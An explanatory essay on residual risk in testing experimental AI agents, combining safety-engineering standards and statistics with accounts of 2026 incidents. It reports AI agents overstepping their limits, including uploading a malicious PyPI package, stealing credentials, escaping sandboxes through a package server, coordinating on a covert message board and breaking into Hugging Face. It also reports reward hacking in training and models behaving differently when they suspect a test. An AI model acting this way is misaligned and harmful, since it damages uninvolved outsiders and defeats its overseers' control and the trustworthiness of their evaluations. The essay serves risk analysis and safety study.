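# Can Safety Measures for Experimental AI Systems Prevent Unintended Real-World Harm? What They Reduce and What Risk Remains

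## The claim and the terms it uses

An experimental AI system is one still in trial, pilot or pre-release testing, so its makers do not yet know well how it behaves in the world. Examples include driverless cars on trial and AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. A safety measure is any technical safeguard, procedure, standard or form of oversight meant to make harm less likely or less severe. Safety engineers generally hold that such measures reduce the risk of harm but cannot eliminate it. Does the same hold for experimental AI, and how much risk do the measures leave?

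One example of unintended real-world harm occurred in 2026, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise called capture-the-flag. The agent had to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. It came across a fictional company's instructions for new employees to install a software package that did not exist. The agent wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the real public registry for Python code. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm unconnected to the test, whose scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The agent's code sent the firm's credentials to a collection point, and the agent used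 them to get further into the firm's infrastructure. Nobody had asked the agent to attack an outside party. Anthropic and the outside supplier of the test environment both thought that the test machines had no internet access, and the agent's prompt included the same claim.

### Risk, and how much of it is too much

Most of the vocabulary comes from Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) wrote for people who draft safety standards. The guide's third edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm, which risk managers also call likelihood, with the severity of that harm. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the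 possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm.

In Anthropic's test, the hazard was an agent with hacking skills and a live internet connection, and the hazardous event was the upload of a package to PyPI. PyPI's security system then limited the harm by removing the package. Exposure is the amount of activity during which harm could occur. It is measured in runs for a test like this one, in miles for a car, and perhaps in actions or hours for an agent at work. Severity is harder to state, because a stolen password is not clearly an injury or damage. For agents, it makes more sense to count any unintended consequence, meaning an effect on people, property or systems that the operator neither asked for nor authorised.

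Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. ISO/IEC assume that some always remains, because all products include hazards. They define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product can still carry some risk. Because readers are likely to take the word "safe" as a guarantee, they advise drafters to avoid it where it adds nothing, and to write "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". In a discussion of autonomous robots, *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes residual risk from the damage left after an accident. Residual risk is a potential for harm, and a test programme can carry a lot of it for months without hurting anyone. ISO/IEC therefore warn that the absence of past incidents does not necessarily mean the risk is low. Incidents involving AI agents can also go unnoticed. Anthropic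 found its own only when it reviewed old test records in July 2026, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

ISO/IEC call a risk tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on society's current values, and they treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator of workplace safety, distinguishes the two terms. In HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), a tolerable risk is one that society is willing to live with for the sake of some benefit, in the confidence that somebody is controlling it properly. Risks below the tolerable region are "broadly acceptable", and no benefit can justify risks above it. For risks of death, HSE puts the lower boundary of the tolerable region at roughly one in a million per year. The upper boundary is about one in 1,000 per year for workers and one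 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". The stricter limit for the public is relevant to AI testing because the people at risk may be strangers, like the security firm, who never agreed to take part and did not know that a test was under way.

American aviation rules are stricter still, allowing a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly use capability thresholds instead, applying stricter measures once a model reaches a certain level of skill. These thresholds indicate that harm is possible but not how likely it is. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual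 risk acceptable, but van Lier and colleagues observe that the Act does not fully settle how to make that judgment. They propose that a residual risk becomes acceptable when it is limited, when it can be publicly justified to those who bear it, and when the assessment stays open to revision.

A regulator can also set a standard without a fixed number. British law asks whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, the owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a further measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis because a measure can be compulsory even when the sacrifice outweighs the benefit (HSE, *ALARP "at a glance"*). In HSE's examples, spending £1 million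 to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

In most workplaces, inspectors compare what the operator does with established good practice. A new technology may have none, and then the operator has to go back to first principles and weigh each further reduction in risk against its cost. Anyone who tests AI agents is in roughly this position. The weighing is difficult because it needs some estimate of the risk, and it may not work at all for the most extreme harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), raises the problem that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity infinite, and offers ALARP (keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable") as a remedy.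 It is not clear that this helps, because no cost could be grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, and the operator would have to adopt every measure that anyone could think of.

HSE says that harm will sometimes occur even where a risk is ALARP, and that the only way to eliminate the risk of an activity entirely is to stop the activity.

### Kinds of safety measure

Some measures prevent the hazardous event or keep it from reaching anyone. One example is a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching anything outside it. Other measures detect trouble. A monitor, for example, is a person or program that watches a system's behaviour to flag or stop harmful actions. A third group responds to trouble, for example by ending a run or warning the people affected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had all three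 kinds in July 2026, when agents in one of its tests took action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, an alert about unusual data transfers gave the first sign of trouble, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. Detection and response can only reduce the harm unless the alarm comes before an action takes effect.

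ISO/IEC rank safety measures by how reliable they are. Inherently safe design comes first because it removes the hazard or reduces the risk through the characteristics of the product itself. Guards and protective devices come second, since even well-designed ones can fail, and information for users comes last, since users may ignore it. In an agent test, the first category would include a machine with no network connection, and the second would include a filter on network traffic. A prompt instruction about which systems are off limits is closest to the third.

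Who imposes a measure also matters. Much of what governs frontier AI comes from its developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published their own policies. Outside evaluators such as AISI set the rules for the tests they run. Standards bodies write documents like Guide 51, which generally aren't binding until a law or contract refers to them. Governments can make measures compulsory, though they may prefer not to. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* describes a proposed American programme that would let the government check powerful models for cybersecurity risks 30 days before release, but only if the developer volunteers.

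### The argument, step by step

The claim that measures reduce harm without excluding it rests on a short argument:

1. An experimental system harms an outsider only if it takes a hazardous action, the action has a route to the world, and nothing interrupts it in time.
2. A safety measure cuts at least one of these links.
3. Every measure can fail, and some hazards are unknown, so that nobody has designed a measure for them.
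4. Measures therefore make harm less likely, but its likelihood does not reach zero.

The first step is close to true by definition, but it describes harm as a single chain of events that starts with one bad action. Van Lier and colleagues note that several minor risks can also add up to a serious one. In that case, no single action may look bad enough to stop. Theorists of accidents in complex systems make a more general version of this objection.

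The 2026 incidents weaken step 2 the most. A measure may be described but not actually in place, as with the isolation in Anthropic's test. Developers may also fall short of their own written commitments. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, argues in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI did so in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose "High" cybersecurity rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that the measures might not appear to meet the required standard, but defended itself by citing the wording of its framework. A measure may also work as designed but address the wrong hazard. AISI's sandbox held, and no agent tried to break out of it. The agents acted through an internet connection that AISI had deliberately left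 open so they could download tools. The American proposal has a similar gap, since it would not cover incidents earlier in a model's development.

There is good evidence for the third step in the case of deliberate attacks on a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts. That figure does not apply to an agent that finds a way out by accident while pursuing a task. Developers respond to weak safeguards by combining several, which helps as long as they do not all fail together. Anthropic's test had what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one false belief defeated more than one safeguard. The network was open, but the model had read that it was offline and mistook real systems for part of the test.

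Even the weaker claim in step 4, that harm becomes less likely, can be false if people change their behaviour in response to a measure. A reviewer who approves an agent's actions is a safeguard only while they actually check them, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises early findings that reliance on AI tools promotes "automation bias", a tendency to trust their output without enough scrutiny. Greater confidence can also lead to more testing. An operator who halves the chance of harm per run and then triples the number of runs should expect 50% more harm than before. ISO/IEC add that a measure against one risk can create another.

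### Two rival views

Some security specialists think the claim is too pessimistic about isolation. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, an AI research group, has called for air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, and Heather Ceylan, the head of information security at the software company Box, wants operators to close every network route out of a test. ZURB's *OpenAI's test model hacked Hugging Face* reports both proposals. Neither specialist promises zero risk, but if they are right, the incidents of 2026 were engineering lapses with known remedies, and good isolation would make the remaining risk negligible. ISO/IEC's ranking supports their view, since a guard on a route can fail, and removing the route eliminates that possibility. Anthropic takes a similar view of its own incidents, which it considers closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment.

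Cost is part of the problem, and Biderman herself expects companies not to pay "until they're forced to". Isolation also defeats part of the purpose of a test. AISI allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and nobody can isolate a driverless car from the road it drives on.

Other critics hold that safety measures mostly create false confidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects artificial superintelligence to end in disaster given the field's current understanding, reviewed five developers' public frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It objects that such frameworks almost never state the residual risk after all available mitigations. This is a fair complaint, but a missing estimate only means that outsiders cannot tell whether the measures work. Ziosi and colleagues describe a practice that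 would make matters worse. Developers often report marginal risk, the amount that a new model adds to a baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. Each increase can then look small while the total risk climbs.

Anthropic's test lends some support to both views. Working isolation would have kept the package off PyPI, but believing the test was isolated also made it seem safe to run the model without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public models. If isolation is the solution, incidents should trace back to gaps in it and become rare once operators close them. If false confidence is the main problem, incidents should cluster where operators trusted one measure enough to drop another or to attempt something more dangerous.

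To decide between them, we need to know for each case which measures were in force, which failed or were missing, what limited the harm, and what anyone can calculate about the risk that remained.

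## How remaining risk is measured

Expected harm is the rate of harmful events multiplied by the exposure and by the severity of a typical event. Suppose an agent deletes a stranger's files in 1 run out of 10,000, its operator makes 50,000 runs a year, and each deletion costs the owner £2,000. The expected total is five deletions and £10,000 of damage a year. Better safeguards might cut the rate a hundredfold, to 1 in a million, which would reduce the expected damage to £100 a year. If use of the agent then rises a hundredfold, the expected damage returns to £10,000 a year.

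A low rate of unwanted actions is hard to interpret without knowing how many responses the model produced. Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model responses) it monitored. At a rate just under 0.01%, ten million completions would produce almost 1,000 such actions.

Expected harm is also only an average. A 1 in 10 chance of losing £10,000 and a 1 in a million chance of losing £1 billion both have an expected cost of £1,000, but few people would treat them alike. The operator will soon learn about the smaller loss from experience, but will probably have no record of the larger one to learn from.

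### What a clean record can show

Operators rarely know the incident rate in advance, so they estimate it from past runs. If n independent runs produced no incidents, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without an incident, the bound is about 3 in 1,000. A rate that high would cause an average of about 300 incidents over the next 100,000 runs.

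The rule follows from the probability of a clean record. If the true rate is p, each run is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n runs are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At any higher rate, the chance of n clean runs would be below 5%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a clean record alone is not enough to establish that.

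Ruling out a lower incident rate takes more runs. To rule out a rate above 1 in a million, an operator needs three million runs without an incident, or about 4.7 million if one incident occurs. The same calculation applies to driverless cars, with miles in place of runs.

Agent tests often violate the assumption that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 clean runs consist of ten tasks repeated 100 times each, and the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the task, the operator has learned a lot about those ten tasks but very little about others. The effective number of trials is then closer to ten than to 1,000, and the upper bound on the share of tasks that lead to trouble is about 26%. (The shortcut would give 30%, but it is accurate only for larger numbers of trials.) The rule also assumes that nothing relevant has changed, so a clean record with one model and set of tools does not necessarily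 apply to another.

### Small counts and missed incidents

Once incidents have occurred, the operator can calculate an interval for the incident rate instead of a single bound. If three incidents occur in 10,000 runs, the obvious estimate is 3 per 10,000, but chance could easily have produced one more or one fewer. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000. At rates below this range, three or more incidents would have less than a 2.5% chance of occurring, and at rates above it, three or fewer would have less than a 2.5% chance.

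| Incidents in 10,000 runs | 95% interval for the rate per 10,000 | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | about 220 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | about 14 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | about 4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | about 1.5 |

Counts this small can make a safeguard look effective when it isn't. Suppose an operator introduces a new safeguard and incidents fall from three to one over the same number of runs. The safeguard may have worked, but if it had no effect, chance would split four incidents at least that favourably about 31% of the time.

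These intervals assume that the operator found every incident. If a search finds only 60% of them, three known incidents suggest a true total of about five, and the interval widens to between 1 and 15 per 10,000. Likewise, if a search would catch only half of all incidents, finding none in n runs gives an upper bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search of its test records missed an incident.

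Operators can only estimate how many incidents a search has missed. One method is to plant artificial incidents in the records and count how many the search finds, though real incidents may be harder to spot. Another method, which ecologists use to count animals, is to run two separate searches and compare the results. Suppose one search finds ten incidents, the other finds eight, and four appear in both. The second search caught four of the first search's ten, or 40%. If it caught 40% of all incidents, its eight finds imply a total of 20. The two searches found 14 different incidents between them, so both missed six. This estimate is too low if the same incidents are hard for both searches to find, which is likely when both rely on similar AI models.

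### Safeguards that fail together

The same problem affects layers of safeguards. Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each fail to stop a harmful action 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both. Engineers call this fraction beta (β). If each barrier fails at rate p, both fail at rate βp + ((1 − β)p)². The shared cause defeats both barriers 1 time in 1,000. The other nine-tenths of each barrier's failures are independent and coincide 0.009 × 0.009 of the time, or about once in 12,300. Adding the two gives 0.001081, or about 1 time in 925. The pair fails almost 11 times as often as it would if all failures were independent, and more than nine in ten of its joint failures come from the shared cause.

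The formula also suggests that an operator should spend money on reducing shared causes of failure before adding similar barriers. A third barrier of the same quality, exposed to the same shared cause, would improve the figure only from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 999, whereas three fully independent barriers would give 1 in a million. Keeping two barriers and halving the shared fraction would improve the figure to about 1 in 1,700. In Anthropic's test, another layer that relied on the same false belief about internet access would have added almost no protection.

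Barriers can also fail together without any single fault that disables both, because some harmful actions are harder to catch than others. Suppose 2% of harmful actions are well disguised, each barrier misses half of these, and both barriers catch everything else. Each barrier then misses 1 in 100 harmful actions overall. Even if one barrier missing a disguised action makes the other no more likely to miss it, both miss a quarter of the disguised actions, or 1 in 200 of all harmful actions.

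Engineers have long tried to avoid this by having separate teams write different versions of the same software. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the practice by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that it is more reliable than using a single version, but no agreement on how much more. There is even less evidence for combinations of AI safeguards. Testing each barrier separately does not reveal the shared fraction, which can be measured only by testing the barriers against the same harmful actions. At a joint failure rate of 1 in 925, an operator would need almost 2,800 such actions to expect even three joint failures.

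### Failure rates too low to test

Confirming a very low failure rate by testing would take an impossibly large number of trials. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability demanded of critical software is often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. A program may therefore be reliable enough without anyone being able to show it.

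Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the immediate prompt for their work was a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours, the same figure as in American aviation rules. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one system or 342 years for a thousand copies running side by side.

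A Bayesian calculation, which updates a prior belief using new evidence, is no more encouraging. If a tester begins with no strong opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about 1 chance in 1,000 of running another million. A tester who was already confident in the software will get a better answer, but mostly because of that confidence, which needs evidence of its own. Other evidence, such as mathematical proofs about the code and the record of similar products, can strengthen a case considerably, but it rarely supports a figure as low as one in a billion.

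*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its most demanding safety level. The paper also reports that the standard's drafters acknowledge that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Few people would demand one failure in a billion hours from an AI agent, but even much looser targets are hard to verify. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 test runs a year and wants no more than one serious incident per century. That requires a rate of no more than 1 in a million per run, and the three million clean runs needed as evidence for it would take 300 years at the laboratory's usual pace. A developer with enough computing power could finish much sooner by running copies in parallel. But long agent tasks are expensive, and developers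 now replace their models every few months. Each replacement is partly a new system, and it is not clear how much of the old test record still applies.

### Extrapolating from small tests

Testers can get around the limit by extracting more information from each trial. A run without a harmful response doesn't show how close the model came to producing one. Repeating prompts many times may reveal that one produces a harmful response once in 100 attempts and another once in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt's chance of producing a harmful response its elicitation probability. It uses the highest values in a small test to predict how likely the worst prompts in a much larger deployment are to produce harmful responses.

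Suppose that, in a small evaluation, the worst 1 in 100 prompts each have at least a 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of eliciting a harmful response, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, with a tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If this pattern continues, the worst 1 in 10,000 will have at least a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst 1 in 100,000 at least a 1 in 10 chance. A tester who saw no harmful responses to 1,000 prompts could then predict that a deployment with 100,000 prompts would include at least one that elicits a harmful response at least one time in ten.

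Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other extremes, gives a reason to expect this pattern. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard distributions, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the largest scores follow one of these three, the Gumbel distribution. The score of the worst 1 in n prompts then rises linearly with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it.

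To test the extreme-value method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The predicted risk of the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was still large, roughly a factor of 50, compared with a factor of 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

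Jones and colleagues also tested something closer to unintended behaviour by agents. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions for an application) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the small evaluation had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

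These results are promising, but an agent that picks the right answer on a questionnaire may still behave differently over hours of work with real tools. Computing an elicitation probability for such work would mean repeating the whole task many times. The forecasts also depend on only ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate, and a small evaluation may not include prompts from the part of the distribution where the straight line begins. The largest deployments tested were at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, while commercial models handle billions of queries.

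The method's most important assumption is that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. It can correct for an evaluation that is too small, but not for one whose prompts are unlike those in real use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the prompts differ, for example because attackers adapt or customers find new uses for a model.

### When a model suspects a test

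Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, can make a test unlike real use even if the tester has copied every detail of the task. Suppose a model takes a harmful action 1 time in 100 when it believes a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation runs but never in ordinary work, the evaluation will show a rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the real rate. More runs would narrow the confidence interval around that rate but would not correct the error.

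Evaluation awareness can also make a test overstate risk, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may act more recklessly if it expects no one to get hurt. This belief seems to have contributed to the PyPI incident. Evaluation awareness therefore makes results harder to interpret, since the true risk could be higher or lower than the one measured.

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that it had used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). But the model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

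In Anthropic's test of this kind, called Siren, each agent gets a routine task in a weakened sandbox, with something outside it that would help to finish the job (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, lists 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a second, hardened sandbox that protects real systems. The agents run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. They have no instruction or permission to leave the sandbox, although some tasks add pressure, such as a tight deadline.

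The results depend heavily on what counts as an event. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without a reasonable justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Which range matters depends on whether an operator is worried about any breach of a boundary or about damage. Neither range estimates how often agents escape in ordinary use, because every scenario contains both a weakness and a temptation.

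Siren also shows how uncertain a measured rate of zero can be. Anthropic tried adding a prompt that describes the sandbox and its rules, a tool for reporting weaknesses, and an automatic check on each command before it runs. With all three in place, the rate of unjustified use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for five other models. If each model faced about 1,700 scenarios once, the rule of three puts the upper bound for those five at about 0.18%, or 1 in 570. That assumes the scenarios are independent, but many share a sandbox. If the sandbox largely determines what an agent does, there are effectively only 26 trials, and the bound is about 11%. The right bound probably lies between these two figures.

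If Mythos 5.2 were as inclined as Mythos 5 to use outside resources, suspicion of being tested would have to suppress that tendency in about 92% of scenarios to explain the whole drop from 39% to 3.1%. A separate audit gives some idea of how common such suspicion is. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for cases in which the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong by cheema (2026), reports that they found strong signs of this in 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. If suspicion had suppressed the behaviour in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and no others, the underlying rate would be about 5.4%, still far below 39%.

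This calculation is tentative evidence that the newer model is better behaved. The 43% comes from a different set of tests, and a scenario with an obvious lure may make a model more suspicious than an ordinary audit would. Investigators can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested if the model does not mention it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that evaluation awareness might be more prevalent than the company believed. Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better on Siren, though it thinks training them to respect boundaries may have helped.

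A similar disagreement followed AISI's test in July. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised they were being tested.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but gives little or no estimate of how it changes behaviour, in either direction or size. Testers could estimate this by running the same scenario with stronger and weaker signs of a test and comparing the rates. If the rate of harmful actions rises as the signs disappear, the original result was too optimistic. If it hardly moves, the result deserves more trust, although even the most realistic version may contain clues that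 the testers have overlooked.

Records of real use avoid most of this difficulty because the situations are not staged. However, an operator can only count the harmful actions that its monitors catch, and some of the harm may have happened by then. A better-behaved model may also get into situations that no earlier record covers. Anthropic has cautioned that better results on behaviour tests do not necessarily mean less risk, because more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions "nobody thought to write down".

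## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises in a sandbox, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also used four accounts belonging to users of other online services.

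OpenAI's agents found a way around working network controls, whereas in Anthropic's PyPI incident the network was open by mistake. The OpenAI case is therefore better evidence of how well isolation holds against a capable model.

### The test and its isolation

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a known software flaw and requires it to retrieve a secret string from a target using only that flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

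OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' hacking ability, and refusals would have lowered their scores. It therefore ran the agents without the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its products. The agents also lacked the products' system prompts and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they take effect.

That left isolation as the main protection for outsiders. Each agent worked in its own container, a walled-off software environment with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal server that could reach the internet, fetch packages from public registries and keep copies. Many agents logged in to this server with the same credential.

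OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated" in its first public statement, on July 21. But in ISO/IEC's ranking, the package server was a guard on a route to the outside, and OpenAI did not know that the server had exploitable flaws. The server was also a likely source of common-cause failure, because a fault in it could connect the agents both to the internet and to each other.

### The warnings, May to July

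The first signs appeared in training. On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not reach the files it needed, and it tried unsuccessfully to get to the internet through the package server. On May 12, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the server to get online. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of the forbidden internet access and saw an agent using the message board.

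A separate package server for each run would have given the agents nowhere to leave notes for each other. A fixed set of packages, loaded in advance, would also have removed the route to the internet, although it might not have suited every task. Reporting the team's observation to the right people would have taken even less effort, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board.

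On June 26, agents gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a security monitor flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, which was still two weeks away, because the responders had found the cause and OpenAI would have lost only some test results by stopping the run. Stopping it would not have fixed the server, but a fuller investigation might have uncovered the administrator access eight days sooner.

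The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed late on July 4. On July 5, responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence that agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline, rebuilt it without the shared credential and blocked the flaws they had found. Tests resumed on July 7.

These repairs did not remove the server's route to the internet or change the research model, part of whose training had taken place while the message board and internet access were available. The rebuilt server came online early on July 6, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8, less than two days later. OpenAI could have kept the tests paused until a separate team, or a closely watched group of agents, had tried to break out of the rebuilt environment. The agents found another flaw so quickly that such a trial might well have found it too.

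Agents set up a new message board on July 8. The following night, the network controls blocked one agent's attempt to get online, and the agent went through the package server instead. An alert about the blocked attempt could have warned staff more than a day before the break-in. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The attack began early the next morning.

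Hugging Face limited the harm by detecting the intrusion and cutting off the agents' access on July 13. Chance may also have helped, because many of the agents stopped running at once at around 01:30 UTC on July 12, and all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had exited by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs but could not identify it.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, a monitor alerted OpenAI to a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including security credentials, and took control of an underlying machine. OpenAI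 has since begun to develop a single switch to halt every run of an evaluation, which could have shortened the delay.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI had discovered its part in the attack only because agents also attacked OpenAI. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI, since its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server.

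### Why the agents looked for another way

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Part of the difference may be due to the time spent on each task, because an agent can finish once it solves its task but keeps looking if it can't.

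Many of the 198 tasks are probably impossible, not just difficult. ExploitGym estimates that in roughly 30% to 40% of all its tasks, nobody could break into the target using the flaw the task names. That is more than the 22% that the 198 tasks make up, perhaps because models solved some of these tasks without using the named flaw.

Participation in the message board also rose with reasoning effort, which determines how much a model reasons before it finishes. OpenAI gave some agents far larger budgets than its products allow, and many ran for days. The number of runs is a poor measure of exposure in such a test, because a run lasting several days offers many more opportunities for trouble than a ten-minute run. An operator who measured the incident rate on short runs would probably underestimate the risk of long ones.

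An agent with an impossible task could have reported the problem and stopped. But OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around such problems in ways the task's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way into the environment where the library was stored, copied the code and received full credit. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time through an interface with no setting for it. It gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly.

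OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the attack. Attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had also increased in one of those runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

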